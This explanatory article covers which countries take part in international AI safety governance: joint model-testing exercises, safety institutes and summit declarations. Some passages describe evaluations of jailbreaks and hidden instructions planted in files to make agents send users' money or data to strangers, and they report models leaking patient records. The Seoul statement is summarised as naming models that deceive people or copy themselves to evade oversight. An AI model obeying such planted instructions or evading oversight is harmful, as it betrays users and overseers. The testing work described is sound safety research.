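# Representation of countries in international AI safety governance

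## What does it mean for a country to be represented in AI safety governance?

AI safety governance is the effort to find and limit the serious risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It includes the tests governments run on powerful models, the commitments they negotiate with companies and one another, the scientific reports they commission, and a small but growing body of law. Much of it happens between countries, because companies offer the same model nearly everywhere. Countries take part very unequally. A few build the most capable models, a slightly larger group tests them together, and most of the 193 United Nations members do neither.

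Counts of signatures and seats treat a country's representation as a yes-or-no matter and leave out how much its government influenced the text. A government can sign a text without having changed it, or help shape one and then not sign.

### How safety differs from AI policy in general

Governments make AI policy for many purposes besides safety. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) reviews a book in which the legal scholar Matthijs Maas divides the field into conventional AI in civilian life, military AI, and "advanced" AI, where the concerns are misuse, mistakes and systemic harm from the most capable systems. AI safety governance mostly concerns advanced AI, especially frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The risks it addresses include AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking,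 and systems that resist correction or shutdown.

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic quarrelled in public over military uses of Anthropic's Claude model. Chesterman takes this as a sign that the communities working on military AI and on advanced AI may not stay separate for long.

Limiting the risks of AI is also different from sharing its benefits. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) study only policies that limit risks. They note that much national AI policy aims instead at access to computing power, skills, models that work in local languages, and a domestic industry. For many governments, they write, these goals are more pressing. So a country can be active in AI policy and hardly appear in AI safety governance.

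Some countries may be absent by choice. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) argue in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the main AI risks in poorer countries have less to do with system failures, the usual concern of AI safety, than with old patterns of extraction and exclusion. A government that agrees might skip a safety meeting because the agenda reflects other countries' priorities. An attendance list doesn't show whether a government stayed away for this reason or because it couldn't afford the flights.

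### Where the frontier developers are

The United States and China develop the AI models at or near the top in capability, though China's inclusion depends on how "near" is defined. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, scores models on a capabilities index. Every model at the top of that index between 2023 and December 2025, when the data end, came from a US developer. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Britain could also be partly included, since Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

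Schwab and colleagues needed a stricter test because they wanted a sample of jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. They ask whether any company headquartered in a jurisdiction has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold they take from a California law. France (home of Mistral AI) and Canada (home of Cohere) are borderline cases. Both companies train general-purpose models, but the estimated computing power they have used is below the threshold.

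The threshold is useful but crude. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is below the threshold, yet GPT-5 outscored xAI's Grok 4, which has an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶. The estimate for Qwen3-Max, a very large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is 1.5 × 10²⁵, also below the threshold. The case for calling China a frontier country therefore rests more on what its models can do than on the computing power used to train them. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), a set of proposals for organising international AI summits, also acknowledges that deciding which countries are "AI-leading" is not straightforward.

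Looser counts include more countries, but most of the models still come from the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 "notable" models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. "Notable" can mean technically advanced, historically significant or much cited, so South Korea's five models do not make it a frontier host. The report assigns models to countries by their authors' institutions, and a model with authors in two countries can count twice.

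Stanford HAI counts 1,618 publicly documented models of all sizes up to 2025 for the United States, 849 for China, 21 for South Asia and 2 for Latin America and the Caribbean. These figures understate activity in poorer regions, where developers document less. For example, they include none of the language models that researchers have built for African languages. Computing power is similarly concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

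### Four places where governments deal with AI safety

AI safety institutes carry out joint testing, the most technical of the venues. These government-backed bodies evaluate advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes the British one as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) compares the early British, American and Japanese institutes. All three are technical bodies inside government whose mandate covers the safety of advanced systems but not AI policy as a whole.

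AI safety institutes mainly evaluate the safety of models. Staff set a model a series of tasks to learn, for example, how much it could help someone break into a computer network. The institutes also do research, contribute to standards and cooperate with institutes abroad. They usually cannot order a company to do anything. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its own findings. Names vary and change, so "institute" here means any body that does this job, including Britain's, which is now called the AI Security Institute.

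In a joint test, institutes from several countries evaluate the same models by an agreed method and compare results. Nine countries and the European Union run these tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members, which do not include China.

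Summits bring together ministers, companies and researchers, and often end with a declaration that governments may sign. The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in a follow-up to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, find growing international engagement at the 2025 Paris and 2026 Delhi summits. Nearly all the resulting texts are non-binding, though there are also a few treaties.

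The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 its General Assembly approved an independent scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the subject. Experts also set out what researchers know about AI risks in scientific reports, the best known of which is the International AI Safety Report. A government usually takes part in such a report by nominating an expert.

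### Participation, representation, influence and inclusion

People use participation, representation, influence and inclusion almost interchangeably, which causes confusion. Participation is a recorded act by a country in an international process, such as joining, signing, attending, nominating an expert or running a test. Representation is the degree to which someone speaks for a country's people and interests in the process, either directly or through a bloc. Influence is a change in an agenda, text, test or decision that would not have happened without the country. Inclusion is access on terms that let a country contribute usefully, which requires money, information and time to prepare as well as an invitation.

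Veruna, an invented country, has six million people and no notable AI company. Its foreign minister attends a summit and signs a declaration that other governments drafted. Veruna sends no experts to any panel and runs no tests.

Veruna has participated, since it signed the declaration and would appear in any count of signatories. It has had no influence, because the declaration would read the same if its minister had not attended. It was not represented in the drafting either, since nobody in the room spoke for Verunans. If Veruna belonged to a regional bloc whose delegate had argued its members' case, it would have had some representation without doing anything itself. Nor was Veruna included, because the summit admitted it only when all that remained was to sign.

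Suppose instead that the organisers had sent the draft six weeks early and paid for two Verunan officials to attend the negotiations. The officials read it and ask for a sentence about reporting AI incidents in local languages, but the other delegations reject it. Veruna now has participation, representation and inclusion, but still no influence. Even if the sentence had been adopted, another delegation might have proposed it anyway. Influence is much harder to study than attendance because it requires estimating what would have happened without Veruna's officials.

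Real cases resemble the first Veruna. Schwab and colleagues record that Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the committee responsible for the Council of Europe's AI treaty only in 2025, after the text was final. No African state had taken part in the negotiations.

A country can also have weight without signing. Sixty countries signed the Paris summit's declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. Signatures would be a poor measure of weight, because they would rank both countries below Veruna even though the United States is home to most of the world's frontier AI developers.

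The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), written by a group drawn largely from Chinese institutes, defines the terms differently. It uses "representativeness" to mean that countries at every stage of development have a substantive part in setting agendas and negotiating rules, and "inclusiveness" to mean equal dialogue and wide consultation. By this definition, a represented country already has something close to influence. That may be a fine goal for a system, but it leaves no way to ask whether countries that get a seat also get results, because the answer is built into the definition.

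### The trouble with "Global South"

Accounts of who is missing from AI safety governance usually name the Global South, a loose term for developing countries, mostly in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. The term covers Singapore, India, Kenya and the small island states of the Pacific, whose positions in AI safety governance have very little in common. Singapore runs its own safety institute and, with Switzerland, has the most AI researchers per head in the world. India hosted the 2026 summit. Kenya belongs to the testing network, and Schwab and colleagues count its draft rules for AI providers among the most demanding in their sample. No Pacific island state has an institute in the network or has hosted a summit.

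Some authors prefer "Global Majority" but use it in different senses. Anthony and colleagues use it for people who have lived with exploitation or marginalisation, wherever they are, and keep "Global South" for states. They argue that harm does not divide neatly by country, citing a commercial algorithm in US healthcare whose racial bias cut the number of Black patients it identified for extra care by more than half. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) applies the term to countries. It treats China as an exception within the group because of its AI resources, and notes that India is building serious capabilities too.

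Counting what governments do requires a term that refers to states, and naming the countries is better still. Countries can also be grouped by their position in the AI economy. Schwab and colleagues use "AI middle power" for a country that hosts no frontier developer but has influence as a market, a regulator or a participant in diplomacy. This group includes Kenya and Nigeria as well as France and Japan. It excludes the countries with the least influence, whose representation is most in doubt.

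### Why representation might matter

People everywhere bear risks from models that someone else built. Schwab and colleagues give the example of models that can produce sexual images of children. The developer's choices about training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can do this, but the images can appear wherever the model is available. Governments in those places cannot license or tax the developer, so it seems fair that they should have a voice where other states discuss what developers must do.

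A country with a fair voice in AI safety governance may still accomplish nothing with it. Chesterman points out that private firms make many of the important decisions, including what to build, how fast, and with what safeguards. A seat among governments may give a country little influence over those decisions. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose case Schwab and colleagues examine, is more pessimistic. Leicht thinks international instruments cannot bind a US government that regards control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity, and that other states should concentrate on how models are deployed.

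A more practical argument is that people won't follow rules without consenting to them. This combines two claims. The World Internet Conference argues that unfair procedures reduce a system's legitimacy and trust in it, and that governments that had no say will feel less bound by its rules. That is plausible, though nobody has measured it for AI. Chesterman argues that bad actors can move to places a regime does not cover, as they do in terrorism and cybercrime, and thinks this is perhaps the strongest argument for wider involvement.

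How far either claim applies depends on the rule. If the rule binds only the companies that train frontier models, agreement between the United States and China would achieve most of its purpose. This is one reason some people would rather start with a small group. If the rule covers how companies deploy models, or how countries report accidents to one another, many more governments need to cooperate.

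The last argument is that testers miss harms in languages and settings they don't know. Anthony and colleagues describe how Tanzania's government tried to use AI tools to decide which roads to repair first. The existing algorithms did badly because they had learned from smooth roads in the United States and Europe, while more than 95% of Tanzania's roadways are partially paved dirt roads. The government and a group of researchers had to label a new set of Tanzanian road data by hand and train an algorithm from scratch.

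A road-grading tool is very different from a frontier model, so the case is only an analogy, but the same mechanism applies. Testers write tasks around the harms they can imagine, and they check answers in languages they can read. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but grants it in Swahili, a team with no Swahili speaker is unlikely to find out. Kenya's signature on a declaration would not change that, but a Kenyan evaluator with access to the model, enough computing power and a few weeks to prepare might find the problem.

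## Which countries test advanced AI models together?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) has ten members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, which is represented by the European Commission's AI Office. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for every joint exercise the Network had published by October 2026 and found three, the latest from July 2025.

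### From one Seoul meeting to the next

The Network goes back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Germany and Italy signed but are not members today, and Kenya became a member without signing. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that by that summer Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had AI safety institutes, and the EU had an AI Office with a safety unit.

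Kenya joined that September, when US cabinet members Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken announced it as the last member for the time being. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents Kenya as taking a place that might have gone to Germany or Italy. Those two countries are still represented indirectly through the EU, as is France, which also has its own seat.

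This episode is the best public evidence of how a country joins. The members do not appear to have published any admission rule. The mission statement that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued at its launch in San Francisco covers "government mandated offices" as well as safety institutes, so a new member would presumably need a public body that does this work, whatever its name. Beyond that, a government that wants to join would have to persuade the existing members.

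The United States was the first chair of the international AI safety network. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists three priorities from the launch: the risks of synthetic content, the testing of foundation models (large general-purpose models), and risk assessments for advanced AI.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and removed the word "safety" from the Network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the coordinator. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the US standards agency NIST. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives more political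 reasons for taking part, which are to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". Neither announcement mentions catastrophic risk. The Network may focus on measurement because governments with different views of AI risk can still work together on it.

The renaming did not change the membership. The lists from December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 all contain the same ten members, and Adan and colleagues still counted ten in November 2026.

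Since the renaming, the Network has mostly produced guidance on testing methods. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points that members agreed on in February 2026. Most are good scientific practice, such as deciding what a test is for before running it and publishing enough detail for others to repeat it. One point, which bears directly on representation, is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. Members had not settled how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, or whether every test should start from a theory of how what it measures could lead to harm.

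In July 2026 the members met in Seoul again, alongside a machine-learning conference. They had just completed their first best-practice document, which UK AISI describes as advice for outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to show its full ability. The document builds most notably on a NIST publication. NIST had already said in February that the emerging consensus reflected many of the American institute's efforts. A member that already has a draft seems to have an advantage in writing the common text.

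### The pilot and the language tests

The first joint exercise was a pilot for the November 2024 launch. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The American institute ran one of them in 14 languages and found that the model did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Adan and colleagues found no African role in that analysis. Other members gave "input", but the pilot report does not name them.

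The second exercise, in February 2025, was much larger. It mainly tested whether a model that handles harmful requests safely in English also does so in other languages. The institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Singapore led this part of the exercise, with Japan as co-lead.

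The testers started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). They translated these by hand and by machine, and native speakers checked the results, which came to more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore then ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its own testing toolkit. A third model, the "judge", marked each answer as acceptable or not. People who spoke the language marked the same answers, and where the marks differed, the human one counted.

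On average, the human markers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15% of those in English, so safeguards were only somewhat weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaking. When Japan's institute ran its own tests, attacks that inserted conflicting instructions into a prompt succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages.

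The judge model was less reliable than the testers wanted. Its verdicts differed from those of human markers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). The differences arose most often when an answer opened with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, when asked about running a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair, a model advised caution and then explained what the test would need. The judge model accepted this answer, but the human marker did not. The true rate of disagreement may be higher, because the markers in this round could see the judge model's verdicts while they worked.

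Britain led a separate strand on cybersecurity. France contributed a benchmark of its own, and Japan and South Korea translated benchmarks.

### Testing agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Every member except the United States took part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest exercise the members had run. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity.

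For the fraud and leakage strand, the testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. They dropped Cantonese and Malay from the earlier list and added Hindi. The tools were simulated, so bad decisions hurt nobody. Some tasks asked outright for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The rest were harmless requests that were easy to get wrong, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contains a password.

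The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the smaller one about 23%. A fail did not always mean harm, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or, on some tasks, if it could not work the tools. Incompetence could also make an agent seem less dangerous than it was. Canada's testers found that in Farsi the agents often began a harmful task but only partly finished it because they could not operate the tools. The testers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

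This time two judge models marked the agents' work, and the organisers left their verdicts off the main sheet used by the human markers. The judge models disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. For most kinds of task, disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. This is awkward because testing teams use judge models when they have too few speakers of a language.

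In the cybersecurity strand, the British, Australian and EU teams ran two open models on hacking puzzles, 40 from one benchmark and 79 from another. They changed one setting at a time to see which affected the score, and most made little difference. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), led to almost no extra successes. The agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, which may have made them look weaker than they were. The American institute took no part, but the teams used its version of the harder benchmark.

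The members treated both 2025 exercises mainly as practice in testing, and the results warrant caution. The fraud and leakage tests ran each model only once in each language, and a difference of two percentage points in a run amounts to about three tasks. The members also kept the scores anonymous, so a government could not use them to choose the safer product.

### Who runs the tests, and what Kenya added

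Members have done very different amounts of work. Singapore and the United Kingdom have a recorded role in all three exercises, and the other members each have a recorded role in two. For each member, the table gives the number of exercises in which Adan and colleagues found each kind of role. The last column counts exercises in which a member either led or designed a new part, such as a set of tasks or a scoring method.

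| Member | Led | Ran models | Led or designed a new part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom (each) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan and the United States (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| European Union | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts come from published reports, which probably cover the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. A zero means the reports record no such role.

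Kenya, the only African member, did more in the third exercise than in the second. In the language tests, its staff marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. They caught mistakes that an English-speaking team could easily have missed. One answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the judge model recorded it as a non-refusal. Other answers repeated the question, drifted into English, or promised to keep a secret word and then revealed it.

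For the agent tests, Kenya's institute also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the fake tools for them. Some of the tasks involved Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and its mobile-money service M-Pesa, which Singapore's institute changed to Airtel and Airtel Money in the Hindi version. Scams first written about a Kenyan payment system therefore became part of the test in other languages. Kenya had influence here in the strict sense, though on a small scale, because those ten tasks would almost certainly not have existed without it.

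The Kiswahili results were poor, with the larger model passing about 51% of the tasks and the smaller one about 20%. The smaller model failed all 29 tasks in which a user openly asked for help accessing sensitive information. The larger model sometimes shared patient records "for research purposes" without checking who was asking. Seah and colleagues include Kenya's recommendations, such as using more Kiswahili-speaking markers and judge models tuned for the language.

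Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, supplied the marking guide and led the analysis. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model itself or has a right to rerun the tests later. They classify its role as "extractive collaboration", meaning that outsiders control the resources and most of the design while African participants supply labour, data or limited design work. That seems harsh for a project in which Kenyan staff designed tasks, wrote up their own language and appear as co-authors. Canada, a rich country, was in much the same position and designed less. Either country may have preferred this arrangement, and using one platform makes results easier to compare.

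Their practical point is stronger. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented computing power set aside for testing. If a new model were good at M-Pesa fraud, Kenyan officials would know what to look for but might still have to ask someone else to run the test.

### Membership does not bring access to unreleased models

All the models in the pilot and the language tests had open weights, so outsiders can download and run them. In the agent tests, one of the two models acting as agents was closed, so users can reach it only through a service the developer controls. Countries outside the Network could also test models like these, but membership made the work cheaper and the results comparable.

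Governments get access to models before release through separate arrangements with developers. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The British institute has relied on voluntary cooperation from the companies. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The other eight members of the Network were not parties to the American agreements.

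Early access matters because the developer can still change or delay the model. Most testers get access later. Adan and colleagues looked at five African projects that measured model performance. None documented access to a model before its release, so the projects' evidence could only come after the developer had decided to release it.

An institute with enough computing power can do a lot of testing on an open model by itself. In the agent tests, France ran the full set of tasks on a model it hosted itself and tried a different prompt for the judge. South Korea compared models of several sizes and found that larger ones usually passed more tasks, with one unexplained exception in the fraud tests. Testers can also examine an open model's internal workings.

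Testers of a closed model normally see only its answers, and the company can withdraw their access. This is enough to find out whether the model helps with a Kiswahili phishing message, but often not enough for a rigorous safety audit. An invitation to mark answers is therefore worth much less than direct access to the model.

### China, India, Brazil and other countries outside

China, the other main home of near-frontier developers, is the most important country outside the Network. Chinese research organisations launched a counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, but it is not a member. An invitation looks unlikely while NIST lists resisting authoritarian influence among the American reasons for taking part.

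The members test models in Chinese, but China does not take part. Australia's institute analysed the Mandarin results, and Canada's analysed the Cantonese ones. Vij and colleagues include a Canadian account of the difficulties. The Canadians translated the prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese, then judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts stopped working as tests, partly because the testers applied their own country's law. One prompt asked for a copy of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which was legal in Canada because the poem's copyright expired there in 2016. Copying it would still have been illegal in Britain, where copyright lasts for seventy years after the author's death.

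India, which announced its own AI safety institute in January 2025, is not a member of the Network either, though the members planned to meet at the summit India hosted in February 2026. The institutes tested Telugu twice and Hindi once without an Indian partner, and Singapore wrote the Hindi analysis. Telugu and Hindi were among the three languages in which the machine judges did worst in the agent tests. Adan and colleagues rightly don't blame India's absence for this, since the judges also did badly in Kiswahili even though Kenya took part. But an Indian institute could have supplied more markers and tasks based on Indian frauds.

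Brazil has no recorded role in any of the exercises, and no Latin American country belongs to the Network. The two exercises in 2025 left out Portuguese, Spanish and Arabic. The institutes chose languages partly by what their own staff could speak, so a region with no member in the Network can easily be left out of testing. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts Brazil's national AI plan at about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than 0.5% for oversight and governance.

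### Do the institutes test the wrong things?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard object to the institutes' mandates, so admitting more countries would not answer their complaint. They argue that the mandates cover frontier models and dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, but leave out the harm that AI systems already in use do to people in the Global South. Most poorer countries lack the other kinds of scrutiny that richer countries can fall back on. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, but they count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of working systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

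Galdon Clavell and Magaard's most striking case is a model that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for risk, to help officials decide which families needed attention. Its developers advertised a score of 0.94 on a common measure of accuracy. The auditors found that it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although the developers had left that age group out of the training data. The auditors finished in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never published it. The findings are serious, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard write for Eticas, which carried out the audit and has an interest in more such work.

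They get two facts about the Network wrong. They count eleven members, which was the number of signatories in Seoul in May 2024, but the Network has had ten since its launch. They also call the International AI Safety Report the Network's first report. A separate group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote it after the 2023 Bletchley summit, and published an interim version before the Network existed. Neither mistake weakens the argument much, but because the Network didn't write the report, the report's choice of topics is poor evidence of the Network's priorities.

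The best reply is that the institutes should take on work they can do better together. Before the launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo argued in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the Network should pick urgent topics that suit the institutes' skills and benefit from collaboration. Auditing the child-welfare model required confidential records from one government and knowledge of how its agencies work, so nine more institutes would have added little. Joint work makes far more sense for a general-purpose model used in all the member countries.

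The institutes' work is also broader than the objection suggests. The members tested for two everyday harms, fraud and leaks of personal data, in Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu. By July 2026 they were also looking beyond models alone. UK AISI points to a paper in which Singapore's institute discusses how to test a complete AI system under realistic conditions, starting from the risks of its actual use.

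Still, testing Llama or Gemma could not have caught the errors in the child-welfare model, which was a purpose-built statistical tool used by one government. The objection correctly identifies a gap, but it is weaker as a criticism of the Network, which is badly placed to fill it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard themselves want the development banks and foundations that pay for such systems to make funding conditional on an independent evaluation.

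## Which countries attend the summits and sign the agreements?

Far more countries have signed a summit declaration than have tested a model with other governments. Twenty-eight countries signed the first declaration in 2023, and 90 signed the latest in 2026. Over that period, the summits' focus shifted from the dangers of the most capable models towards wider access to AI and its economic benefits.

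The summits have no membership or permanent secretariat. The host government decides whom to invite and leads the drafting of any agreement. The agreements are not legally binding.

| Summit | Countries that signed | African countries among them | Of the US, China and the UK, who did not sign | How the text dealt with safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 | 3 | None | Main subject, including possible catastrophic harm |
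| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 | 3 | China | Named severe risks and promised work on thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | 7 | US and UK | One short paragraph |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 | 12 | None | One of seven themes, with voluntary measures only |

The figures leave out international organisations, though the EU signed all four texts. The Seoul figure is for the ministers' statement, because only ten countries signed the leaders' declaration. Eighteen countries signed all four texts, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda. The United States, China and Britain each signed three.

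### Bletchley Park and its smaller second meeting

Britain held the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The day before, the UK government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), named 27 other governments, as well as companies including Alibaba and xAI. It also named 46 universities, think tanks and other non-commercial bodies. Only one of these, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, was African.

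The summit's guest list and the declaration's signatories differed slightly. The UK government's list of signatories to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes Chile, which was not on the guest list. New Zealand was on it but did not sign until October 2024. The three African signatories were Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or because the models don't do what their makers intend. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They gave developers a special responsibility for safety, including testing, and promised to study the risks together and write national policies. They also supported helping developing countries build AI capacity, which became a theme of the later summits.

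A smaller group met on the second day to discuss safety testing. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's summary, lists its members as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, along with leaders from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. The group did not include China, India, Brazil or the three African signatories. Six months later, the governments in the group signed the Seoul statement that led to the testing Network.

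### Seoul: the most detailed text on safety

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. Leaders met online on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that the hosts kept the Bletchley guest list and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). China's reasons are unclear. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, also did not join, while Mexico signed for the first time.

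The official participants list, the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes 20 governments. Eight countries that signed are not on it: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. They may have signed remotely, or the list may be incomplete. Either way, ranking countries by attendance would give a different order from ranking them by signatures.

The ministers' statement, which the Australian government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), covers safety in more detail than the other three summit texts. It describes two kinds of severe risk. A model might give real help to terrorists or other non-state actors trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

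The ministers then agreed to work on thresholds, the points at which such a risk would be severe without added safeguards. For the first kind of risk, a government would have to decide how much help with a weapon is too much and how to measure that help. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

The Seoul summit's agenda also covered innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. Critics said this diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive, and CSIS sees some merit in that criticism. But the extra topics didn't weaken the safety passages, which were more specific than Bletchley's.

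### Paris, and two refusals

Participants from more than 100 countries attended the Paris summit in February 2025. The final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Reports of "60 countries", such as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, may therefore include the two organisations. The Law Gazette counts 60 governments in addition to the two organisations, so some lists may be slightly longer.

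The seven African signatories were Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. The African Union Commission also signed, which gave the union's other 48 members some indirect representation, at least formally.

Most of the statement concerns access to AI, jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest, and safety is reduced to a short paragraph. In it, the signatories praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments from those summits, and pledged to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to reliable information. The statement doesn't mention weapons, loss of control or the thresholds.

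The United States and Britain refused to sign, apparently for opposite reasons. The American government gave no formal explanation, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The British government told the BBC that it agreed with much of the statement but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and a more serious treatment of national security.

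Some doubted the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to tell what the government disagreed with in the text. A University of Oxford commentary, *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, attributes the refusal partly to Britain's alignment with the United States, which Downing Street denied.

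Britain's complaint fits the statement, which contains little about security. But a year later Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, which is no stronger on security or global governance, and this time the United States signed too. This fits the Oxford reading better, though one later signature is weak evidence of why a government refused in 2025.

Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye signed at both Bletchley and Seoul but are also missing from Canada's list. The list doesn't show whether they objected to the text or never got round to signing it.

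### New Delhi, where nearly everyone signed

India hosted the fourth summit from 16 to 20 February 2026. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports that more than 100 countries sent representatives and that the leaders of Bolivia, Brazil, France, Mauritius, Spain and Sri Lanka attended. One participant described Chinese attendance as "almost nonexistent", because the summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year, but China still endorsed the declaration.

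The New Delhi Declaration came out a day late with 88 signatories (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026), and it stayed open for signing after the summit. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, according to the Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The 91 in that headline included international organisations. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and IFAD, a United Nations fund for rural development.

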